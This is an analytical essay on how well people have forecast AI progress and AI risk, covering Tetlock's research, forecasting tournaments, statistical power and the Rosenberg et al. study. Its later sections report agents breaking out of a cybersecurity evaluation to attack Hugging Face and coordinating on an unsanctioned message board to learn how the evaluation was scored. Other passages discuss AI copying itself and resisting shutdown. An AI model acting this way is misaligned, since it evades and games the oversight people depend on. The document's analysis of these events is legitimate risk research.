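| LEAP experts | 2025 | FrontierMath | Too late | More than 3 years |
| AI Futures Project | 2025 | Benchmarks, revenue, computing power | Too early | Progress at about 75% of the forecast pace |
| Company leaders | 2024–25 | Coding, agents, human-level AI | Too early | Waits up to three times as long, by Todd's rule |

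Before 2012, forecasters mostly predicted that advances would come too early, except in board games, where they erred in both directions. In nine of the eleven rows from 2020 onward, they expected too little progress. The forecasters' fields, their methods, or the kinds of questions they answered might explain this pattern. The rows are not a random sample, and several cover only one or two people, so they cannot be used to rank the fields by accuracy.

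### Fields that answered the same questions

AI researchers appear in the table four times, and their errors include both overestimates and underestimates of progress. Roboticists disagree just as much. Hans Moravec expected human-level robots by 2038, while Rodney Brooks thinks the work has barely begun.

Comparing one field with another is harder, because people mostly forecast their own subjects. For example, linguists predicted the limits of language models, and chess players predicted how well computers would play chess. Brooks and the car executives both forecast progress in self-driving cars, and Brooks was far more accurate, but the executives had a commercial incentive to be optimistic, which may explain the gap better than their field does.

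The best evidence comes from studies in which several groups answer the same questions. In the LEAP panel, economists, computer scientists, industry staff and policy experts gave similar forecasts. Their scores will therefore be similar whatever happens, so discipline cannot matter much on those questions. Forecasts differed far more within groups than between them. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the top quarter of superforecasters expected AI to score at least 60% on the hard programming test LiveCodeBench Pro by 2030, while the median expert expected about 33%.

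AI experts beat superforecasters on all four AI questions in the 2022 tournament, but training in AI is only one possible reason. Another is that some people hear of results early. In a comment on *AI forecasting two years in*, one participant wrote that he had skipped the question on the MMLU exam benchmark because he had known GPT-4's score many months before the public did. That advantage comes from personal contacts, which a machine learning professor may not have.

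Practice at forecasting matters too. Jacob Steinhardt, who ran the Hypermind contest, had almost the same median forecast for the 2024 MATH score as the tournament's AI experts, 80.7% against 80%, but his 95th percentile was 97.5% and theirs was 95%. A year later, the Metaculus crowd gave a 7% chance that the score would exceed his 95th percentile and a 15% chance that it would exceed theirs. For a well-placed 95th percentile, that chance would be about 5%. Steinhardt attributes the difference to his practice with calibration, since most new forecasters make their ranges too narrow. 80,000 Hours likewise notes that a researcher can publish papers about one type of algorithm without being good at judging trends across the whole field.

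### What Tetlock found about experts

The best-known evidence that credentials add little to forecasting comes from Philip Tetlock, who helped lead the 2022 tournament. For his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, he collected some 28,000 predictions from about 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. He and the writer Dan Gardner summarize the results in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Cato Unbound, 2011).

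Tetlock's project ran for almost 20 years. Collins explains in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that participants divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. Tetlock scored their calibration and discrimination. Discrimination is high when a forecaster gives probabilities near 1 to events that happen and near 0 to events that don't.

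On average, the experts barely beat a rule that gave every outcome a one-in-three chance. They did slightly worse than a rule that simply extended the recent past, and formal statistical models beat everyone. Experts with more years of experience did no better, and neither did experts forecasting in their own specialty. *The Limits of Expertise*, from The Scholar's Stage, quotes Tetlock's conclusion that leading academics were no better at reading events than "attentive readers of the New York Times". But Berkeley undergraduates, who stood in for people without specialist knowledge, did far worse than the experts, so some knowledge helped a great deal even though more of it added little.

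Only thinking style separated better experts from worse ones. The experts Tetlock called hedgehogs applied a single big idea to everything and often called events certain or impossible. Those he called foxes drew on many sources and were less sure of themselves. Foxes had better calibration and discrimination. They also learned more from surprises, changing their probabilities by about 59% of the amount their earlier answers implied, compared with 19% for hedgehogs. If those answers implied a change from 20% to 60%, a typical fox would have gone to about 44% and a typical hedgehog to about 28%.

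The overall results of the 2022 tournament were similar, but Tetlock's account fit the AI questions less well. It suits politics, where one year usually resembles the last and a newspaper reader can keep up, but the best score on the MATH benchmark jumped in a single day in 2022, and few newspaper readers would have noticed. Recent knowledge helped on the AI questions, and a long career in the field does not guarantee it.

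The economist Bryan Caplan, who bet on AI's exam grades, thinks Tetlock was too hard on experts. He argues that the one-in-three rule looked good partly because the questions offered only sensible answers, so nobody could forecast that the economy would grow by a million percent. Expertise might matter more when questions ask for a date, because they leave more room for absurd answers. The surveys of AI researchers offer little support for this, since a change of wording moved the researchers' forecasts by decades.

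Tetlock's findings on thinking style are also hard to apply to AI. A forecaster with one big idea does well while that idea is right. Since 2020, someone who believed only that AI would keep improving as companies spent more on computing would have beaten many careful forecasters who weighed several views. In 1984, someone equally committed to hand-written knowledge would have bet on Cyc. According to the Long Now Foundation's (2007) summary of a talk by Tetlock, hedgehogs (forecasters with one big idea) sometimes get the most distant predictions right, such as civil war in Yugoslavia, but also make many that fail, such as a Dow Jones index of 36,000. We therefore can't tell from a single success, like Eric Schmidt's forecast about mathematics, which kind of forecaster he is.

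Averaging many forecasts removes some of the hedgehogs' error. In Tetlock's data, the average of the hedgehogs' forecasts was about as accurate as the average of the foxes' forecasts and beat 95% of individual hedgehogs, because their extreme errors canceled out. Averaging has this effect only if the errors point in different directions. In 2022, both groups in the tournament underestimated AI progress, so combining their forecasts could not have corrected the error.

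Tetlock's work also suggests some caution about detailed scenarios, which are popular in AI forecasting. He asked experts whether Canada would break up, then divided the possible outcomes into many narrower stories. The probabilities they gave should have added up to 1, but they added up to 1.58 on average and 2.09 for foxes, who found every story plausible. Even after their answers were adjusted to add up to 1, foxes were only as accurate as hedgehogs. Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario did well anyway, perhaps because he followed one line of events year by year instead of assigning probabilities to dozens of branches.

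### Trends and arguments about intelligence

For chess, a forecaster's method seems to explain accuracy better than their field does. Extrapolating the rise in search depth worked far better than Douglas Hofstadter's argument from what chess requires of a mind.

A few dozen respondents to the AI Digest survey explained their forecasts, which allows a more recent comparison. On RE-Bench, a set of machine learning problems, Epoch AI found that people who anchored on past rates of improvement tended to forecast scores between 0.9 and 1.2. The actual score was 1.13. Many who forecast lower scores gave no real reason, and some of the higher forecasts exceeded the test's theoretical maximum of about 1.82. On the hacking test Cybench, respondents whose forecasts were too low often cited the difficulty of the tasks and did not extend the existing trend.

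Several arguments about what a task requires failed because people correctly described how humans do the task but wrongly assumed that a machine had to do it the same way. Some respondents expected slow progress on OSWorld, a test of using a computer, because they thought it required understanding images, a weakness of language models. But a system can do much of the test without looking at the screen. Deep Blue had likewise won at chess without general intelligence.

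This kind of argument can also produce dates that are too early, as it did for Douglas Lenat's Cyc project. But it sometimes works, as when Brooks argued from what bodies need to move and handle things. His caution about robots has held up well.

Trend extrapolation has also produced failures, including most of those before 2012. Moravec and Vernor Vinge extrapolated the growth of computing power, which grew roughly as expected, but Vinge's thirty-year forecast failed because computing power was not a measure of intelligence. Chess ratings were a better guide because they measured chess ability directly. Even direct measures can mislead, as Go ratings would have in 2014.

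Forecasters also have to choose which stretch of a trend to extend. For the length of programming tasks that AI can complete, the 2024 doubling time of 185 days gives roughly 15-fold growth over two years, and the 2025 doubling time of 135 days gives 42-fold. Todd forecast growth that was too slow because he compromised between old and new rates. Some AI Digest respondents forecast too high a score, close to 90%, on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified because they reasoned that scores rise quickly in the middle of their range. Todd and these respondents all extended trends, so the method alone cannot explain the direction of their errors.

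### Benchmarks, everyday use and robots

Researchers in the 2016 survey underestimated progress in text and coding and overestimated it in games and robotics. The same people made both sets of forecasts at the same time, so neither their field nor the period can explain the difference. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament similarly underestimated progress in AI and overestimated it in climate technology.

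The kind of question may also explain part of the change between periods. Most scored forecasts from before 2012 concerned human-level AI or technology in everyday life, and optimists did worst on them. Many of those since 2020 concern benchmarks and mathematics, and pessimists did worst. Some cases separate the two explanations:

- On well-defined tasks before 2012, skeptics could already be badly wrong, as Drew McDermott was about chess and Piet Hut about Go.
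- On broad goals since 2020, optimists have still missed, as Elon Musk did with his date for AI smarter than any human.

These cases suggest that what people forecast mattered more than the decade in which they forecast it. But Herbert Simon's predicted date for chess was thirty years too early, even though chess is a well-defined task. The two surveys of AI researchers are even harder to explain this way, because they put the same 32 questions to the same field in 2016 and 2022, yet only the second group expected far too little progress. Whether a forecast came just before a burst of progress must also matter.

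The evidence on real-world use doesn't clearly favor either side. Epoch AI's review quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's view that models become more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predict, "but more useful at the rate the long timelines people predict". Benchmark results mostly supported him, as did the absence of large effects on employment. Revenue did not, because it grew faster than even the AI Digest respondents expected. Revenue and employment are different measures of usefulness, since customers can pay for AI long before it replaces workers.

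The categories are also easier to draw once the results are known. They help with prediction only when someone gives a reason in advance, as Brooks did for robots. Companies can measure progress on benchmarks quickly and train their models for similar problems, which may help explain why scores rise faster than people expect.

### How many questions it would take

Even a careful comparison of two fields would need far more questions than any AI tournament has resolved. Suppose both groups answer the same questions, and the difference between their squared gaps varies from question to question with a standard deviation of σ. If their true Brier scores differ by δ, the number of independent questions needed is:

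n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / δ)²

The two constants correspond to a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. With σ = 0.25 and δ = 0.06, the formula gives about 136 questions. It assumes that the questions are independent draws from the same kind of event and that the average difference is roughly normally distributed.

A gap of 0.06 is fairly large. A forecast's expected penalty rises by the square of its distance from the event's true probability, so 0.06 is the difference between someone who always gives the right probability and someone who is always off by about 25 percentage points. When events have even odds, the per-question difference between their penalties has a standard deviation of about 0.25, so the assumed σ is reasonable. If the second person is off by only 10 points, δ falls to 0.01 and σ to 0.10, and the test needs about 785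 questions.

AI questions are not independent, however. If every pair of questions has the same correlation ρ between their score differences, n questions carry as much information as this many independent ones:

effective n = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With ρ = 0.2, the 38 resolved questions in the 2022 tournament would provide as much information as 38 / 8.4, or about 4.5, independent questions. The table shows how this correlation affects the chance of detecting a gap of 0.06. The row for 69 questions matches a set of AI forecasts that Open Philanthropy commissioned from Metaculus in 2019. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reports that 69 of the 111 questions in that set had clear answers by June 2023.

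| Questions | Chance of detection if independent | Effective number if ρ = 0.2 | Chance of detection if ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 32% | 4.5 | 8% |
| 69 | 51% | 4.7 | 8% |
| 136 | 80% | 4.9 | 8% |

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm 5% of the time when no gap exists, so an 8% chance of detecting a real gap is nearly useless. Adding similar questions hardly helps, because the effective number of questions cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is five when ρ is 0.2. That value is only illustrative. The true correlation across all 38 questions may be lower, since topics such as hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons have little to do with each other, but the correlation among the four AI questions is probably higher.

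When those four questions are scored as yes-or-no events, the AI experts lead by 0.24 in Brier score, mostly because AI progressed quickly. They gave all four events higher probabilities than the superforecasters did, and all four happened. If AI had stalled and none had happened, the superforecasters would have scored better on all four, by 0.06 on average. The experts' lead has a p-value of about 0.015 if the events are treated as independent, but this overstates the evidence because the outcomes are correlated.

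Recruiting more people doesn't solve the problem either, since everyone who forecasts the same event faces the same surprise. Epoch AI's comparison of people with early and late timelines included hundreds of respondents but only five benchmarks from one year. A test with many people but few events can show who did better in 2025, but it is weak evidence of who will do better when conditions change.

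*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, with a running record of each forecaster's accuracy. If each year added 20 questions with a correlation of 0.2 between them, and different years were independent, the record would still take about 33 years to reach the equivalent of 136 independent questions. LEAP is due to run until 2028, and the Forecasting Research Institute plans to compare the accuracy of different "schools of thought" as well as professions.

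Organizers could learn more from the same questions by scoring the order in which forecasters expect AI to reach milestones. This would separate knowledge of AI from a general expectation of fast or slow progress, because a general speedup makes many forecasts too late at once but doesn't necessarily change which task comes first. However, it would give no credit for getting the dates right. The AI researchers surveyed in 2022 did poorly by this measure.

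## What a forecasting record says about risk

Even if a tournament could show who understands AI progress best, people would still have to decide how far to trust those forecasters on danger. The probability of catastrophe is roughly the product of two factors:

P(catastrophe by a date) = P(very capable AI by that date) × P(catastrophe by that date, if such AI arrives)

One can estimate the risk from powerful AI by multiplying the chance that people build it by the chance that it then causes a disaster. This estimate leaves out disasters that weaker AI might cause. A record of forecasting capabilities bears directly only on the first chance. Very few of the scored forecasts were about the second, which depends on such things as whether people can control AI.

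A few forecasting questions bear more directly on risk. AI Digest's respondents gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would report a higher level of risk from biological and similar weapons, which it did. Epoch AI points to another study in which superforecasters and biology experts also drastically underestimated how much AI would help people with work related to such weapons. Most AI Digest respondents were worried about AI and most superforecasters were not, so people on both sides made this error.

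*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports the figures needed to separate the two factors for its 11 skeptical and 11 concerned forecasters. It defines powerful AI as AI that exceeds human mental performance in more than 95% of economically relevant areas. The middle row below is the bottom row divided by the top row. It is only a rough guide because the figures are group medians.

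| | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, if it arrives (implied) | 0.13% | 23% |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |

The overall estimates differ about 170-fold, and the first factor explains none of that difference. The first factor matters more for nearer dates, because the danger over the next ten years depends heavily on whether very capable AI arrives in 2028 or 2060. The pace of progress can also affect the second factor, because an early arrival leaves less time for safety research and new laws.

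### A Bayesian example

The four AI questions from the 2022 tournament can illustrate how much a record should change a reader's mind. Under Bayes' rule, the reader multiplies their starting odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability one group gave to what happened divided by the other group's probability. The AI experts gave what happened about 2.3 times the probability that the superforecasters did for MATH, 3.5 times for MMLU, 2.2 times for QuALITY and 3.7 times for the Olympiad gold medal.

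If the four results were independent, multiplying their ratios would give about 65. A reader who started at even odds on whose view of the pace of AI progress to trust would then be 98.5% sure of the AI experts' view (65/66). But all four results may reflect one surprise, that language models improved faster than expected. In that case they count as a single observation with a typical ratio of about 3, and the reader would be only 75% sure (3/4).

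The truth probably lies between these values. If the results had a correlation of 0.5 with one another, they would count as 1.6 independent questions under the earlier formula for the effective number of questions. The likelihood ratio would then be about 5, and the reader would be about 84% sure.

To turn this into a risk estimate, suppose a reader puts the chance of catastrophe by 2050 at 10% if very capable AI has arrived by then. The AI experts' median date for advanced AI was 2046 and the superforecasters' was 2060, so assume they would give it a 55% and a 40% chance, respectively, of arriving by 2050.

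The last column of the table shows the risk estimate of a reader who also weights each group's estimate by how much they trust the group. In the tournament, the median AI expert gave a 12% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 2.13%.

| Value of the evidence | Trust in the AI experts | Risk by 2050, changing only the pace view | Risk by 2100, adopting the groups' risk estimates |
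|---|---|---|---|
| Before any evidence | 50% | 4.8% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 75% | 5.1% | 9.5% |
| 65 | 98.5% | 5.5% | 11.9% |

Even overwhelming evidence about pace raises the first reader's risk estimate by less than one percentage point. The same evidence raises the second reader's estimate much more, and more still if that reader began with little trust in the AI experts. With initial trust of 10%, the risk estimate would be 3.1% before the evidence, 4.6% if the evidence favors the experts by 3 to 1, and 10.8% if it favors them by 65 to 1.

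The second reader assumes that a group that was right about test scores is also more likely to be right about catastrophe. The tournament gives little support for this, since participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with their risk estimates. If general good judgment is what carries over between subjects, then all 38 resolved questions are relevant. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well on those questions. That evidence would have a likelihood ratio close to 1, so it would barely change the reader's estimate of the risk.

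### Eight weeks of argument

Critics of the 2022 tournament suspected that its participants had never properly engaged with one another. Partly to test this, Rosenberg and colleagues ran their smaller study in April and May 2023, and published it in 2024. They chose skeptics who, in the tournament, had put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 below 1%, and concerned participants whom they expected to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%.

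The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The skeptics read a series of essays on AI risk, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and the two had to summarize each other's views.

The groups barely converged. The median skeptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the 11 concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because of how governments and the public had responded to AI, not because of anything the skeptics had said. In a final survey, both groups could summarize the other side's best arguments well, so misunderstanding probably isn't the main cause of their disagreement.

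Part of the gap comes from the strict definition of existential catastrophe. It meant extinction, or a collapse that keeps the human population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The groups came closer together on less extreme outcomes:

| Outcome | Skeptics | Concerned | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | 167 |
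| AI causes the death of over 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% | 32 |
| Any of several very bad outcomes from AI, by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% | 4.6 |
| Any of the same outcomes within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |

The last two rows include extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in human well-being. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary thought extinction was perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general, and that the study's focus on extinction might be misleading. Someone who sees only the two sides' estimates, 20% and 0.12%, could easily miss that many of the skeptics considered their own estimates worryingly high.

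### Questions that would change their minds

The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions with answers due by 2030 that would change their risk estimates. They and the organizers produced about 250 ideas. The organizers turned 33 of these into questions for forecasts of about ten minutes, and four into questions that participants were to spend about an hour on. One of those four ran to 2070.

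For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and what the risk of existential catastrophe would be if it happened. The organizers then calculated what the risk would be if it didn't happen, because the two estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average to the current one. Suppose Alice puts the risk at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and she would raise her estimate to 28% if it did. If it doesn't, her estimate should be (0.20 − 0.35 × 0.28) / 0.65, or 15.7%.

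The same rule limits the probability a skeptic can assign to a large rise in their own estimate. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently believe there is more than a 10% chance that they will later put it at 1% or higher, because a 10% chance of a 1% estimate already accounts for the whole 0.1%.

The table shows some of the most informative questions and one about mathematics that turned out to matter very little. Each figure is a separate group median, so the rows do not average out exactly.

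| Event by 2030 | Group | Chance it happens | Risk if it does | Risk if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The median superforecaster puts AI-caused extinction at 5% or more | Skeptics | 5% | 1% | 0.02% |
| Top superforecasters are at least 90% sure that technology able to kill everyone will exist by 2100 | Skeptics | 20% | 0.75% | 0.19% |
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their risk estimates | Concerned | 20% | 6% | 32% |
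| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | Concerned | 11.5% | 40% | 19% |
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | Skeptics | 1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| | Concerned | 25% | 25% | 23% |
| AI solves one of several famous mathematics problems | Skeptics | 20% | 0.12% | 0.10% |
| | Concerned | 10% | 20% | 24% |

For each group, the most informative question that would be resolved by 2030 was whether people who shared its outlook would change their minds. If the safety researchers halved their estimates, the median skeptic would not change their own. One skeptic explained, "They seem to think very differently to me."

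Learning the answer to the question about METR would be expected to narrow the disagreement most, but only by about 5%. For a typical pair of one skeptic and one concerned participant, the expected gap would fall from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, mostly because the concerned participant would become less worried if METR found nothing.

Some predictions would not settle the disagreement about risk even if they came true. The median concerned participant gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year by 2070, and the median skeptic gave 2%. But ten of the 22 participants said such growth would raise their risk estimate, eight said it would lower it, and four said it would not change it. Some thought it would show that people could control powerful AI, and others thought it would mean that dangerous AI was near.

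People may also be poor judges of how they would react. In a quick forecast, the median concerned participant said two AI disasters of increasing size would raise the risk to 37%. When the organizers asked for a more careful forecast on the same question, the answer was 17%, below the group's starting estimate.

### The questions that have answers so far

The mathematics question is the clearest one that readers can already judge. It concerned whether AI would be responsible for solving an open Millennium problem, an open problem from David Hilbert's 1900 list, or the Collatz conjecture about whole numbers. For a solution to count, people had to have found its key pieces by prompting an AI system. The Riemann hypothesis is on both lists, and Levent Alpöge proved it with Claude in November 2026. Unlike the LEAP question on the Millennium problems, this one did not require the Clay Institute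 to accept the proof.

The skeptics had given this a 20% chance and the concerned participants 10%, so their squared gaps are 0.64 and 0.81. The skeptics were therefore slightly less wrong about a milestone that almost everyone expected to come later than it did. One question cannot show that risk skeptics forecast better, but this one is a counterexample to the idea that skeptics are simply the people who underestimate AI.

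Both groups' answers in 2023 imply that they should now change their minds only slightly. The median skeptic's risk estimate would rise from 0.10% to 0.12%. The median concerned participant would become slightly less worried, though the reasons are unclear from the quick forecasts. Their real reactions may be stronger. Concerned participants often said that particular government policies would hardly affect their estimates, but several lowered their estimates during the project because governments had started to pay attention.

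The METR question remains open, although recent events have come closer to the outcome it describes. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

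Besides hacking and coordination, the question requires AI to copy itself and resist being turned off in realistic conditions. Another reader of the institute's summary asked what resisting shutdown would involve. An AI might only have to keep spare copies running on several commercial cloud services, or it might have to break into secured private computing clusters, which would be far harder. Judges could reach opposite verdicts on the same evidence depending on which of these they required.

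In a related question, participants forecast whether a developer would try to disable or destroy an expensive AI system after it sought power. The concerned participants gave this a 30% chance and the skeptics 5%. Autonomous hacking counts as seeking power under the question's terms, so the July attack probably meets the first condition. The second is met only if OpenAI then tried to disable or destroy the system.

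### Surprise as a reason for doubt

Rosenberg and colleagues left open how much people should trust a side's risk estimate for 2100 if its AI forecasts for 2030 prove mostly right. The best argument for trusting it more is that people form their views on AI's pace and danger together. Several of the skeptics' reasons for expecting little danger were about pace. They argued that human-level AI was harder than experts thought, that it might need fundamental breakthroughs, and that 2100 was too soon for AI able to cause extinction. AI's progress since 2023 has weakened these reasons, so risk estimates based on them should rise.

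The argument is weaker against the skeptics' other reasons, because a forecaster who was wrong about every benchmark could still be right about those. The skeptics also thought that killing everyone would be extremely hard, that AI systems had no clear motive to do it, and that people would respond to early signs of danger.

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, counts himself among the people who were wrong. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that, if asked about an AI takeover twenty years earlier, he and many colleagues would have called it wildly implausible that a superintelligence could emerge from a hacker's basement without warning. They would have said that the time to panic would come after AI agents had broken out of containment and conspired to hack websites, and after AI had solved major mathematics problems,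 perhaps even the Millennium problems.

Aaronson wrote this in September 2026, a week after OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof, and he thinks both signs have now appeared. He objects to people who respond to each new achievement by saying nobody ever doubted AI could do it, then naming another one to wait for. He asks instead whether the news of those weeks would have looked to him in 2006 like the start of runaway AI progress, and he says it would have. He now believes Yudkowsky was right about what the greatest challenge to civilization in their lifetimes would be.

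This is a strong argument against anyone who set those conditions. But Aaronson reconstructs what skeptics used to say without quoting dated statements, and other skeptics set different conditions. The skeptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' study wrote theirs down in advance. A solution to a Millennium problem would barely have changed their risk estimates, while a finding that AI could escape human control would have multiplied them by ten.

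Of Aaronson's two signs, the mathematics proof is evidence about capabilities, while the agents escaping containment are evidence that people may fail to control AI. Both signs came before any catastrophe, as the skeptics of 2006 had expected, and without the sudden leap that Yudkowsky had pictured. Because warnings lower the risk if people act on them, the events of 2026 partly support Aaronson's old view, but they also undermine his old complacency.

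Surprise should also make people less sure of extreme estimates. Suppose a skeptic who puts the risk at 0.12% decides there is a 20% chance their reasoning is badly wrong, in which case the risk would be 5%. Their new estimate is 0.8 × 0.12% + 0.2 × 5%, or about 1.1%, roughly nine times the old one. Someone who starts at 99% and also gives a 20% chance to the risk being 5% ends up at about 80%. Yudkowsky's early dates, which proved wrong, are a reason for him to make this kind of correction too. Garfinkel made a similar argument when he warned against deferring to Yudkowsky.

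### Risk skepticism without slow AI

The skeptics' best argument is that they can accept rapid progress in AI capabilities and still expect little danger. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known version of this argument in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They think AI may eventually change the world as much as electricity did, but over decades and with people remaining in control.

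Their first reason is slow adoption. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the time people and organizations take to change how they work. Factories took about forty years to gain much from electric power, because owners had to redesign buildings and production lines around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly in the same way, especially where mistakes are dangerous and regulators demand proof of safety.

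The skeptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' study reasoned similarly. Although they saw a 90% chance of powerful AI by 2100, their median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045. The skeptics expected many important tasks to still need people even after AI could do 95% of mental work, as had happened with self-driving cars, and they expected AI to take longer to acquire physical skills. They also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

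The evidence on adoption is mixed. AI has had little effect on employment so far, but AI companies' revenue has grown very fast. Slow adoption limits the harm from AI in hospitals or power grids, but it offers less protection against an AI that escapes from a laboratory, which could do harm before other industries adopted it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in their developer's own tests.

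Narayanan and Kapoor's second reason is that people can limit an AI system's power to affect the world even when they cannot limit its intelligence. They recommend ordinary engineering precautions, such as monitoring AI systems, restricting what they can access and building in ways to stop them. The July attack is evidence against the assumption that companies would reliably take such precautions. It does not show that the precautions cannot work, and a visible failure may persuade companies to apply them more strictly.

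The AI Futures Project's reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, rejects the slow timetable. If AI can do most AI research inside a few companies, its capabilities could grow rapidly while the rest of the economy is still adopting earlier versions. A good record of forecasting AI research would be relevant to this dispute about speed, but less relevant to whether people could keep the resulting systems under control.

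Narayanan and Kapoor did make some predictions about capabilities, namely that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Rosenberg and colleagues asked a similar question about forecasting, whether an AI system would be more accurate in 2030 than a team of ten superforecasters on 100 questions. The concerned participants gave this a 33% chance and the skeptics 19%. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep control partly because AI's advantage in such tasks will be small, so a clear win for AI would damage the essay's argument more than another mathematics proof would.
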